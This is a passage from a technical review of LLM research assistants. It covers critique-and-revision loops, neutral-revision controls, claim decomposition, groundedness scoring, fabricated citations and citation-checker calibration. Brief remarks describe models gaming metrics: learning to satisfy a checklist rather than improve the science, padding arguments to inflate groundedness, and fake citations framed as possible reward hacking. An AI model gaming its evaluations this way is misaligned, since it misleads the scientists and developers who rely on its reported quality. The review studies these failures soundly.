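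GPT-4o mini found 49.4% of the known limitations with a single prompt and 57.9% with three specialised prompts. One of the three asked for weaknesses the authors mention in passing, another for an audit of the methods, and the third for an outside reviewer's comments. Adding a fourth prompt, with passages from papers that the reviewed paper cites and papers that cite it, raised the figure to 64.9%. The small model Llama 3 8B also did better with three prompts than with one (66.5% against 62.0%), but adding the fourth cut its score to 56.1% at best, so the extra text helped only the stronger model, as with retrieval.

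These percentages measure only how much of the known list a critic finds, so a critic that makes very many complaints will score higher. That may be why Llama beat GPT-4o mini when each used a single prompt. False complaints also matter in a revision loop, because the writer will act on them.

Feedback also differs in how specific it is. In Madaan and colleagues' ablation, replacing specific comments with generic ones cut the score for rewriting reviews from 43.2 to 31.2, but the score for speeding up code only from 27.5 to 26.0. A checklist such as *EvoIdeator*'s forces the critic to be specific and makes drafts comparable, but a writer can satisfy an item like "states a concrete test" by adding a sentence that describes a poor test.

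Co-Scientist uses six types of review: the quick review, full review and deep verification described in the first section, plus an observation review, a simulation review and a recurrent review.

In the observation review, the system checks whether the hypothesis would explain puzzling results in earlier papers better than existing explanations do. If so, it adds those results to the hypothesis as support. Gottweis and colleagues note that this review often finds nothing important, as in their ALS example. In the simulation review, the system works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step and lists the points where it could fail. This review relies on the model being able to predict how real biological or physical systems behave. Where it can't, the failures and successes it simulates are likely to be hallucinations.

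The recurrent review repeats the full review with the lessons that the Meta-review agent drew from earlier reviews added to the prompt. The Generation agent uses these lessons selectively, so that new hypotheses don't all converge on what earlier reviews favoured.

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the pooled lessons make reviews more accurate. Each review includes a score, and they measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct hypothesis scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. In one dataset, the hypotheses were 1,680 proposed answers to questions from GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The lessons barely raised AUC, from 0.629 to 0.634. In the other, the hypotheses were 600 ideas from a task based on 200 recent biology preprints, where the goal was to rediscover a paper's hypothesis without seeing the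 paper. AUC rose from 0.521 to 0.597.

The second gain is much larger, but without the lessons the reviewer could barely tell right ideas from wrong ones on the task that most resembles real research. Even with them, it would give the wrong idea the higher score about 40% of the time, though recurrent reviews go mainly to hypotheses that already rank near the top, which are probably harder to tell apart than a random selection. Even so, a reviewer this weak will often ask for changes to a correct hypothesis.

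### Letting the revision compete with the original

Co-Scientist keeps the original in the tournament when it adds a revision, which reduces the damage from s in the arithmetic above. A revision that spoils a correct draft does harm only if the spoiled version also ranks higher. This protection depends on the quality of the ranking, though, and an LLM judge may well rank the longer, more polished text higher. Keeping both versions also requires more reviews and comparisons.

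The Evolution agent can fill gaps, combine or simplify ideas, make an experiment more practical, or repair a faulty assumption identified during review. Gottweis and colleagues tested the agent as a whole, so their results don't show which kind of revision helped.

In the first test, a revised answer ranked first on 134 of 150 GPQA questions. On those 134, the best original answer was correct 70.9% of the time and the best revised answer 75.4%, a difference of six questions. The 95% confidence interval for this 4.5-point gain runs from −2 to 11, so the result is compatible with no effect or a small loss. Leaving out the 16 questions on which an original answer ranked first probably biases the comparison towards revision, because higher-ranked answers in this system tend to be correct more often.

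The second test used the biology preprints, with an automatic quality score from 1 to 10. The average score of the best hypothesis rose from 4.7 to 5.6, and the interval for the gain, 0.05 to 1.7, just excludes zero. The gain is respectable, but it reflects a model's scores rather than a scientist's judgement or an experiment.

Neither test included a control in which the system put the same effort into something else. Revised hypotheses are extra attempts, and the best hypothesis tends to improve as the number of attempts grows. A fair comparison would let the Generation agent write the same number of new hypotheses, or have the model rewrite its drafts without any criticism.

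### Criticism or just another attempt?

In that second control, called neutral revision, the model is told to improve its draft but not what is wrong with it. Any gain that also appears under neutral revision comes from rewriting, not from the criticism.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, ran this comparison on computer-science ideas. For each of 150 papers from 2021 and 2022, he asked GPT-4o to propose the paper that should come next, then had each idea revised twice. He compared the ideas with later papers that cited each source, all from 2024 onwards and so after GPT-4o's training data ends.

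The main measure was the embedding similarity between an idea and its source paper. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and lower scores mean the idea is further from the source. GPT-4o's first drafts averaged about 0.77, much closer to the source than the real papers that cited it, which had a median of 0.620.

Four groups of ideas got different feedback. One got its similarity score and advice such as "take a bigger step". Another got a written review of at most 80 words from a separate GPT-4o call. A third got feedback on how close it had come to the real later papers, information that no system in real use could have. The fourth, neutral group got only an instruction to write an improved version.

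| Feedback | Similarity of first draft | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score and advice | 0.766 | 0.679 | −0.087 |
| Written review | 0.766 | 0.703 | −0.063 |
| Closeness to later papers | 0.761 | 0.729 | −0.032 |
| None (neutral revision) | 0.766 | 0.722 | −0.045 |

Neutral revision, which gave no information, moved the ideas about half as far as distance feedback did and over two thirds as far as the written review did. Both kinds of feedback had a real effect beyond this. On 150 new papers, distance feedback moved the ideas 0.040 further than neutral revision, and the written review moved them 0.023 further. With GPT-5.4 mini, a model from 2026, these differences were 0.040 and 0.029.

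An idea can move away from its source in a useless direction, and similarity to the closest real follow-up fell slightly in all four groups. Aguilar Martín therefore built a second measure that captures only direction, not distance. To check that it could detect steering, he showed the model the title of one real later paper, and the ideas turned measurably towards the other papers that cited the same source. The written review achieved 13% of that turn beyond neutral revision (interval −32% to 46%), and distance feedback achieved 34% (interval 0% to 70%). Criticism therefore moved the ideas further from the source, but there is no clear evidence that it moved them towards where research went next.

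This is the most careful test of revision for research ideas so far, but what it measures is narrow. Embeddings do not measure whether a claim is true or supported. Two LLM labellers agreed that only 3.9% of the citing papers continued the source's work, while most of the others cited it as background or for comparison. Aguilar Martín registered the tests in advance, but he saved the plan for the first neutral control together with its results. He avoided this problem in the replication by fixing its tests before generating any ideas, although only his own records show when he fixed them.

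Pei, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *DeepInstructor*, using quality scores. Their critic searches a graph of judgements extracted from 58,607 peer reviews. If an idea relies on a model correcting its own wrong answers, for example, the critic can look up what reviewers said about earlier papers that tried this. It then comments on the idea's novelty, significance and feasibility. The control was the prompt "Please improve your idea".

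Over three rounds, GPT-4o mini gained an average of 0.121 points on a ten-point scale with DeepInstructor's comments and 0.068 with the generic prompt. Both gains are tiny, and more than half of the larger one appeared without any specific criticism. GPT-4o gained 0.203 with DeepInstructor's comments, but that model had no generic control, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the comments.

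The scores may also be unreliable. The starting ideas averaged 6.20 for feasibility in the GPT-4o runs and 5.57 in the GPT-4o mini runs, so the scorer seems to have changed with the model. It may have been DeepInstructor itself. The largest gain with GPT-4o mini was in significance. But when Pei and colleagues compared DeepInstructor's scores with those of human experts, the GPT-4o mini version came within one point of the expert score for significance on only 3% of ideas. A higher significance score from that version is therefore very weak evidence that an idea improved.

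### Criticising the plan or the finished work

*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested when criticism should happen. Its benchmark has 50 open-ended questions about data from single cells, such as how certain signalling molecules change in ageing muscle. The questions come from findings in *Nature* and *Cell* papers that the researchers could reproduce from the published code. An agent called Biomni has to plan an analysis, run it and interpret the results. GPT-4o then compares the answer with the published finding, fact by fact, and scores it from 1 to 5. On a sample of 25 answers, its scores agreed closely with human experts' scores.

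Biomni normally has no critic. The researchers added one either just after the first plan or at the end, when the agent was ready to submit its answer. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | No critic | Critic on the plan | Critic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Criticising the plan lowered the score for both models. At that point nobody has looked at the data, so the critic can only compare the plan with its own idea of a good analysis. Biomni also changes its plan as results come in, and may well discover some of the problems without a critic. A critic at the end can see the results and the answer, so it can identify a missing analysis.

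Even then, the benefit depended on the model. GPT-OSS improved by about 15%. (The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a single run.) Qwen did slightly worse with the critic than without it.

Panigrahi and colleagues also split the questions by their original score. With the end critic, Qwen's 33 lowest-scoring answers rose on average from 1.20 to 1.48, while its four best fell from 4.67 to 3.64. This seems to happen because weak answers have more room to improve and strong ones have more room to get worse. But some of the pattern would appear without any critic, because a question that scores unusually low in one run will tend to score higher in the next, and an unusually high score will tend to fall. The averages over all 50 questions avoid this problem, but they lack a neutral control, so some of GPT-OSS's gain may come from the extra work the critic triggered rather than from what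 it identified.

### What happens with more rounds

A second round of feedback can undo the gains from the first. In the limitations study, an LLM judge scored each list of weaknesses for depth, originality, practical usefulness and coverage of topics. Lists that scored below 8 out of 10 went back for revision with the judge's comments. With GPT-4o mini, each of the four roles had four scores. One round of feedback raised 15 of the 16 scores, but a second lowered 12 of them, and some ended below their starting point. For example, the simulated reviewer's originality score went from 7.25 to 7.48 and then to 6.92.

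The exception was the role that looks for limitations mentioned in the paper. It started with the lowest scores and improved in both rounds, with depth rising from 6.17 to 6.82 and then 7.46. This again suggests that revision helps most when the first draft is weakest. The second-round declines elsewhere are more notable because the same judge wrote the comments and gave the scores, which should have favoured the revised lists.

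Feedback raised Llama 3 8B's precision (the share of the limitations it listed that matched a known one) from 36.6% to 44.8%, but lowered its recall (the share of known limitations it found) from 66.5% to 53.8%. Al Azher and colleagues explain that the model polished the points it already had and stopped looking for others. For an assistant that proposes hypotheses, the equivalent would be a shorter, more credible list that leaves out unusual ideas.

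They also had a judge rate the Llama lists for faithfulness to the paper and for soundness, the closest these experiments come to measuring hallucination. Feedback made the lists tidier but not noticeably more accurate. Faithfulness rose slightly for two of the three roles and fell slightly for the other, and soundness fell very slightly for all three.

*DeepInstructor* shows a similar peak with GPT-4o mini. Averaged over its three criteria, the gain over the original idea was 0.08 points after one round, 0.17 after two and 0.11 after three. With GPT-4o the gain was still growing in the third round, so the best number of rounds probably depends on the model. Stronger models generally seem to make better use of criticism. OpenScholar's feedback stage, described in the previous section, improved GPT-4o's citations but slightly worsened those of a much smaller model.

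Extra rounds are also pointless if the critic has no real objections. Choi and Song (2026), in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, had GPT-5 propose methods for 30 machine-learning problems and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them. The average validity grade was between 4.97 and 5.00 out of 5 in every condition, even when GPT-5 had to build on ideas picked at random from other papers. A loop that revised a draft only when its validity grade fell below 4 would almost never revise anything. The novelty grades averaged about 4, which also left little room to separate a good draft from a mediocre one.

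When a system uses such grades to decide when to stop revising, it can appear to have a revision step even though nearly every draft passes unchanged. Something similar may limit ShadowMiner, the system that looks for gaps in a knowledge graph. Its regeneration step replaced only one of 12 selected hypotheses, so any effect on the final list would be very hard to detect. Developers can spot the problem by recording how often the critic flags a draft for revision and how often the revision alters the central claim.

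### Training a model to use criticism

Most of these systems prompt an existing model to respond to comments. *EvoIdeator* instead trains the model to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward comes from the same kind of checklist that supplies the comments, so the model is trained to turn specific criticisms into better drafts.

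This fits with Kamoi and colleagues' finding that large-scale training can make self-correction work where prompting does not. Training might also help smaller models, which tend to use feedback poorly. However, the model may learn to satisfy the checklist instead of improving the science. If a judge accepts vague test plans, training will reward them. Developers therefore need to evaluate the trained model with a method that wasn't used in training, preferably expert review or an external check such as an experiment.

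### How many rounds, and when to stop

These experiments support one round of criticism as the default, applied to a finished draft rather than a plan. The critic should identify a specific fault in a specific passage. If it can't, the draft should be left unchanged, because a general instruction to improve it can lead the model to change parts that were right. This applies most strongly to drafts that are already good.

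A system should keep the original draft until there is better evidence for the revision than the critic's own approval. A tournament like Co-Scientist's does this automatically. A simpler system can save both versions and show a scientist what changed. It can also keep a few unrevised hypotheses on the final list to limit the loss of variety that Al Azher and colleagues saw with Llama.

A second round makes sense when there is new information, such as a paper the first search missed, the output of a program or a comment from a specialist. It can also help when the first round left a serious fault that the critic can point to. Otherwise, the second round is mostly the same model trying again with the same knowledge, and the limitations study suggests it may well make things worse. The evidence for a third round is even weaker, consisting of one gain with GPT-4o on a scale that may have been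 the critic's own.

The best setting varies with the model, so a developer should test a setting before relying on it. A few dozen questions with known answers are enough for a first look. The test should compare the first draft with the results of one round of real criticism, two rounds, and neutral revision with the same number of rewrites. If real criticism does no better than neutral revision, the critic is not worth its cost, and the money would be better spent on retrieval or more first drafts.

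Every revision also creates new text that nobody has checked. A model told that "the mechanism is vague" may add a precise mechanism, with a concentration and a citation, that no source supports. The claims in the revised draft therefore need checking against the sources again, including those in passages that were correct before the rewrite.

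## Checking claims and citations against sources

A hypothesis and its supporting argument may contain a dozen factual statements, some taken from papers and some that the model added while revising. It is easy to overlook one wrong number in a good argument, so a claim checker takes the text apart and looks up each statement separately. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the hypothesis and its reasons into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check one at a time.
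2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the text.
3. Retrieve evidence for each claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence entails the claim, meaning that if the evidence is true, the claim must be true as well.
5. Drop, repair or flag the claims that fail.

Two methods from 2023 established most of the techniques for checking a model's claims. FActScore, by Min, Krishna and colleagues, splits a model-written biography into atomic facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. In Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test its facts, answers them and corrects the draft to match. In some versions it answers without seeing the draft, which makes it less likely to repeat its own mistakes. But the model answers without looking anything up, so the method can't help with facts the model never learned. Checkers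 for scientific hypotheses therefore usually add retrieval.

### Splitting a hypothesis into claims

Suppose an assistant writes, "Fish oil may relieve Raynaud's syndrome. It lowers blood viscosity, which is high in these patients and causes their attacks." The second sentence contains three claims: that fish oil lowers blood viscosity, that patients with Raynaud's syndrome have high blood viscosity, and that high blood viscosity causes the attacks. The tool that splits the text into claims has to replace "it" with "fish oil" and "these patients" with "patients with Raynaud's syndrome", because a search for "it lowers blood viscosity" would return papers about aspirin and dehydration.

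*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives a prompt for splitting sentences into verifiable claims. The model selects the part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies how its parts relate to each other, and then splits it. The model can stop early and report that a sentence contains nothing to verify or makes no sense out of context. A checklist prompt then tests whether the resulting claims stand alone and preserve the relationship between the parts of the original sentence.

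Splitting a statement into separate claims can easily lose the relationship between its parts. "Drug X inhibits gene Y in mouse cells at high doses" might become "drug X inhibits gene Y" and "the experiment used mouse cells at high doses". A checker could then find support for each claim in two unrelated papers, even if nobody had reported the original finding. The splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) guards against this by requiring every name, number and qualifier to appear in some claim, with nothing added. One version of the method also judges each claim a second time, alongside the full original statement.

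Some statements shouldn't go to the checker. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating every claim as verifiable unfairly penalises a text for its examples and hypotheticals. The central claim of a hypothesis is also a conjecture, so it makes sense to list it separately from the reasons for it.

### Groundedness

KnowHD, the checker that Xiong and colleagues introduced together with TruthHypo, follows the same steps. An LLM splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into atomic claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves PubMed papers with BM25 and keeps the few highest-ranked ones that also pass a minimum relevance score. It can also use a knowledge graph, from which it takes every stored fact whose two terms both appear in the claim. An LLM then judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim. The score for a hypothesis h is

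groundedness(h) = (claims in h that the evidence supports) / (all claims in h)

Suppose the checker returns these verdicts on the reasons for the fish-oil hypothesis:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Fish oil lowers blood viscosity | Yes |
| Patients with Raynaud's syndrome have high blood viscosity | Yes |
| Cold triggers the attacks | Yes |
| Less blood reaches the fingers during an attack | Yes |
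| Viscous blood flows more slowly through narrow vessels | Yes |
| High blood viscosity causes the attacks | No |

Five of the six claims have support, so groundedness is 5/6, or 0.83. If the list also included the hypothesis itself, which no source supports yet, the score would fall to 5/7, or 0.71. KnowHD does include the hypothesis along with its reasons, so it slightly lowers the score of any idea that goes beyond the literature.

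The score is also easy to inflate. Adding four textbook facts about circulation would raise it from 0.83 to 0.90 without fixing the weak step. Rewarding groundedness, whether in training or in choosing among drafts, may therefore make arguments longer without improving them.

### Are well-grounded hypotheses more often right?

TruthHypo includes the correct relation for each pair of biomedical terms, so Xiong and colleagues could compare groundedness with accuracy. GPT-4o-mini gave the right relation for 61.0% of chemical-gene pairs when it had the graph as well as papers. Accuracy was 72.8% among its answers with groundedness above 80%, which is a useful difference, but more than a quarter of these answers were still wrong. Some of the gap may exist because well-studied pairs are easier both to find support for and to guess correctly.

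A system can use the groundedness score to choose between drafts. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five answers for each pair and kept the one with the highest score. With papers and the graph in the prompt, accuracy across all pairs rose from 59.9% for a single answer to 63.4%, about 70 more correct answers out of 2,024.

Without papers or the graph in the prompt, choosing among the five answers by groundedness gave 59.8%, and taking the most common answer gave 61.9%. One possible reason is that a model working from memory can add true general statements about the two terms to any answer, and the checker would find support for them regardless of which answer was given.

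Groundedness also depends heavily on where the checker looks. These are the percentages of claims that KnowHD judged supported in GPT-4o-mini's reasoning about chemicals and genes:

| Evidence the writer had | Checked against graph | Checked against papers | Checked against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 67.3 | 74.5 |
| Graph | 49.9 | 51.1 | 73.0 |
| Papers | 47.2 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| Both | 50.6 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

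When the writer had used the graph and the checker read only papers, about half of the claims looked unsupported, a larger share than when the writer had no evidence at all. This doesn't show that the graph made the model hallucinate, because keyword searches probably often miss the supporting papers. A chain in the graph often runs through genes and chemicals that aren't in the question, and each link may come from one obscure paper that is hard to find among all the others containing the same terms. Once the checker could read the graph as well, the supported share rose from 51.1% to 73.0%.

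A checker therefore needs at least the sources that the writer had. The highest scores in the table have the opposite problem. The writer and the checker searched the same PubMed collection with the same method, so the checker would often retrieve the same papers that the writer had used. Agreement with those papers is useful to know, but it doesn't protect against errors in the papers themselves.

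Xiong and colleagues also tried KnowHD on open-ended hypotheses. GPT-4o-mini wrote five for each research background, and the researchers paired the best-grounded with the worst-grounded whenever their scores differed by at least 30%. This gave 54 pairs, with average groundedness scores of 83.9% and 40.6%. When two experts picked the hypothesis in each pair that they thought more likely to be true, they chose the better-grounded one 59% of the time.

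The evidence for even this modest preference is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.027 suggests. That value matches a one-sided test on 108 separate judgements, two for each pair. A two-sided test on the same data gives about 0.054, and the judgements weren't independent, because both experts saw the same pairs and agreed on 80% of them. Nobody had tested either hypothesis in a pair, so the experts were also only giving opinions about which was true.

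### When one false assumption matters

Groundedness is an average that weights all claims equally, but the claims in an argument rarely matter equally. The score falls by the same amount whether the draft is wrong that fish oil lowers blood viscosity, which would leave the hypothesis with no basis, or wrong about the typical age of patients, which an editor could correct.

*The Warrant Gap* uses a stricter rule, under which a statement passes only if every atomic claim in it passes. This suits fact-checking, where one wrong detail makes a statement false, but it would reject a good hypothesis for a minor error.

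Co-Scientist's deep verification review, described in the first section, handles this better because it checks whether a false assumption is fundamental to the hypothesis. According to Gottweis and colleagues, the review looks for faulty reasoning and inaccurate experimental protocols as well as false facts. For the leukaemia project, one version used probing questions, much as Chain-of-Verification does.

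A chain of assumptions deserves this attention because the chance that all of them are true can be much lower than the chance that any one is. If a hypothesis depends on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A reviewer who finds each step convincing could easily give the whole argument a much higher probability.

The weak point is that a language model decides which assumptions are fundamental, and it may also judge them from memory. Gottweis and colleagues measured how search affected the Reflection agent's reviews in general. On a set of published ideas known to be correct, search raised the average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46 out of 10. But a search for a published idea can find the paper that proposed it, and because the set had no wrong ideas, we can't tell whether the reviewer got better at telling right ideas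 from wrong ones. On the GPQA science questions, which did include wrong answers, search raised AUC only from 0.643 to 0.651.

### Does the cited source exist?

Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists and that it supports the sentence. *OpenBioRQ* gives an example that passes only the first check. An agent wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic disease, but the PubMed number it gave belonged to a real article about eyes that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the right trial in its text.

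Checking that a cited paper exists is easier than checking that it supports the claim, and models have become better at citing real papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) takes its baseline from a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand. They found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

Models that search the web invent fewer citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links that ten models and agents cited. It counted a link as invented if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the rates ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%, though some of the "invented" pages may have existed, because the archive is incomplete. Of the two agents that search in many steps and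 write long reports, OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5% and Google's 13.3%, so a longer search does not guarantee better links.

All ten systems are from 2025 or earlier. The more recent biomedical agents in *OpenBioRQ* invented under 1% of their citations, probably in part because their tools return PubMed IDs that they can copy. The rate also depends on the field. *OpenBioRQ* contrasts its result with that of ResearchMath, a similar project in mathematics, which found that models had made up almost 54% of references.

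Invented references now also appear in the literature that assistants read. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Real references can fail to match a database because of typing errors or missing records, so the team measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before LLMs. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a social science archive. That implies about 147,000 invented references in these four collections in 2025. Most were spread across many papers, with one or two in each.

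Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026) checked references in biomedical papers one by one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports their results: one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. According to *Practical Neurology*, they could not determine the cause, which might be misuse of AI, deliberate misconduct or "paper mills" that sell fake research. They also estimated how many of their detections were correct, but not how many invented references they missed.

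Conference audits show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that the share of papers with suspected invented references at three language-technology conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Human review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. An assistant that copies citations from other papers' reference lists can repeat these references without inventing any itself.

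### Audits and tools can be wrong too

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of references in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. He corrected this in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text corrupted the identifiers. None of the 939 references it had flagged as phantoms was fabricated. In a second audit, he used the papers' source files and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

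Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real papers into a citation for one that does not exist. One of them cited *Self-Refine*, the paper that introduced the feedback loop described in the first section, with the correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier exists would accept it. Even an automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, so he had to find the others by reading the entries.

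Ready-made tools raise a great many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand, 33 of which had serious problems:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

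The two tools that caught nearly all the faulty references also flagged about half of the sound ones. Many of these false positives come from extracting references from PDFs and from gaps in the databases. A hypothesis generator can avoid the extraction problem by storing each paper's identifier, title and authors when it retrieves the paper, and comparing the final citation with that record.

Asking an LLM whether a reference exists is less reliable. In an early test reported in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human labels 96% of the time, but always answering "real" would have scored 88% because most of the references were real. On a harder set, the judge's accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for always answering "real", and most of its errors were real references that it called fabricated.

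Giving the writing model a tool to check its links works better than asking for its opinion of them. Rao and colleagues let three models test their own links while answering 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated access. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had just flagged, in one case over 14 rounds.

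### Does the source support the sentence?

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. A database lookup cannot detect this, so a person or model has to read the cited passage and compare it with the claim. A worked example shows how many errors remain after an imperfect check.

Take 1,000 claims, of which 200 are unsupported. Suppose the checker catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 800. It removes 160 unsupported claims and misses 40. It also removes 80 good claims and keeps 720. So 760 claims pass, and 40 of them, or 5.3%, are unsupported. In general, if b is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of these that the checker catches, and f the share of good claims that it wrongly rejects, then

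unsupported share after checking = b(1 − c) / [ b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f) ]

The filter cuts the share of unsupported claims from 20% to about 5%. But a hypothesis depends on several claims. If six claims all pass the filter and errors are independent, there is still a 28% chance that at least one is unsupported.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the writer improves. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the same checker catches 40 of them but also rejects 95 supported claims. About 70% of the claims it rejects are then false alarms, and a scientist who reviews them may well start to ignore the warnings.

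Real checkers vary enormously in where they strike this balance. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five of them on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people have labelled. The next table applies the error rates they measured to the 1,000 claims in the example:

| Checker | Good claims lost (of 800) | Unsupported claims missed (of 200) | Unsupported share after checking |
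|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80 | 40 | 5.3% |
| AttrScore-3B | 80 | 92 | 11.3% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 400 | 16 | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 432 | 16 | 4.2% |
| RAGAS | 560 | 8 | 3.2% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 600 | 6 | 2.9% |

None of the five checkers does as well as the hypothetical one in the example. AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task, accepts most supported claims but misses nearly half of the unsupported ones. The other four miss very few unsupported claims but reject at least half of the supported ones.

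These error rates probably overstate how many good citations the checkers reject in ordinary use. When Goo and colleagues ran the same checkers on the cited answers of research agents, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the checker. Even the strictest checker accepted over 80% of the citations, so it cannot have rejected three quarters of the good ones, as it did on SciFact. Agents often stay close to the wording of the passage they cite, which may make their claims easier to match.

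The sixfold range makes systems hard to compare, because two developers using different checkers could report 3% and 18% for the same answers. The checkers also differed in which citations they flagged. They mostly agreed on which citations had support, but their agreement on which ones to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A figure for wrong citations therefore means little unless the checker is named. This applies to the figures in earlier sections too, such as *OpenBioRQ*'s 15.9% and 10.6%, which came from two different judges.

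Newer models seem to be better at checking claims against sources. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three recent models with human annotators at judging whether sources supported the claims in search answers. All three models agreed with one annotator on at least 90% of claims. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that this annotator marked unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one, with only a few false alarms.

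Agreement with a second annotator, who labelled different claims, fell to between 80% and 90%. Grok 4.1 Fast was the weakest of the three and missed 14 unsupported claims. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the much older GPT-4o-mini also agreed closely with the majority of three people when sorting citation failures into types (0.79 to 0.88 after correcting for chance). Neither test used research papers. The improvement may be smaller there, because whether the evidence matches a claim can depend on a dose, a cell line or a statistical test.

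### Setting the threshold

Goo and colleagues found that three of the checkers were about equally good at telling supported from unsupported claims, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on SciFact. They differed mainly in the score a claim needed to pass. The designer can therefore set this threshold based on how many errors the project can tolerate.

Their method is called split conformal calibration. People first label a sample of citations, and the checker gives each one a score for how likely the passage is to support the claim. The designer takes the n citations that people labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold τ at position k:

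k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the share of unsupported citations that the designer is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 unsupported citations and α = 0.1, k is 90, so τ is the 90th lowest score. The system then flags every new citation that scores τ or less. The next unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the system has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

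This works with a mediocre checker, but a worse one has to flag more good citations to reach the same catch rate. The guarantee holds only if new errors resemble those in the sample. If people label obvious mismatches and the assistant makes subtle ones, such as confusing a mouse study with a human one, the real catch rate will be lower. Goo and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating with unsupported citations from the field where the system will be used. For a hypothesis generator, that means having a specialist label a few hundred of the citations it produces.

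### What to do with a claim that fails

Deleting every rejected claim is simple, but it also removes good claims, which made up a third of those rejected in the worked example. It can also hide a gap in the argument. If a system deletes "high blood viscosity causes the attacks" from the fish-oil draft, groundedness rises to 1 because the remaining sentences are all well supported, but the argument still depends on the deleted claim. Deletion is best kept for details that the hypothesis doesn't need.

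Many failures can be fixed by citing a different source. This was true of the vaccine figure in *OpenBioRQ* and of ten of the 23 unsupported statements in PaperQA2's gene articles. Goo and colleagues' system first looks for a better source among the other passages the writer had. It ranks them with BM25, which found the right passage about as often as the best open language model they tried. BM25 matches words and can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, so the checker has to approve the new passage before the system changes the citation.

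If no source supports a claim, its wording may be too strong. Changing "causes the attacks" to "may contribute to the attacks", for example, would turn an unsupported assertion into a conjecture. The system should then list the conjecture among the assumptions that an experiment needs to test. The reworded claim also needs to be checked, because it is new text.

Any claims still unresolved need a flag that a person can act on. In Choi's ShadowMiner system, a single optional model call compares all the generated statements with their cited evidence. This uses little compute, but the model doesn't judge each claim in isolation as it does in KnowHD or deep verification. A more useful record would give the claim, the exact passage, the checker's verdict and whether the hypothesis depends on the claim. Such records are rare. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems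 in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

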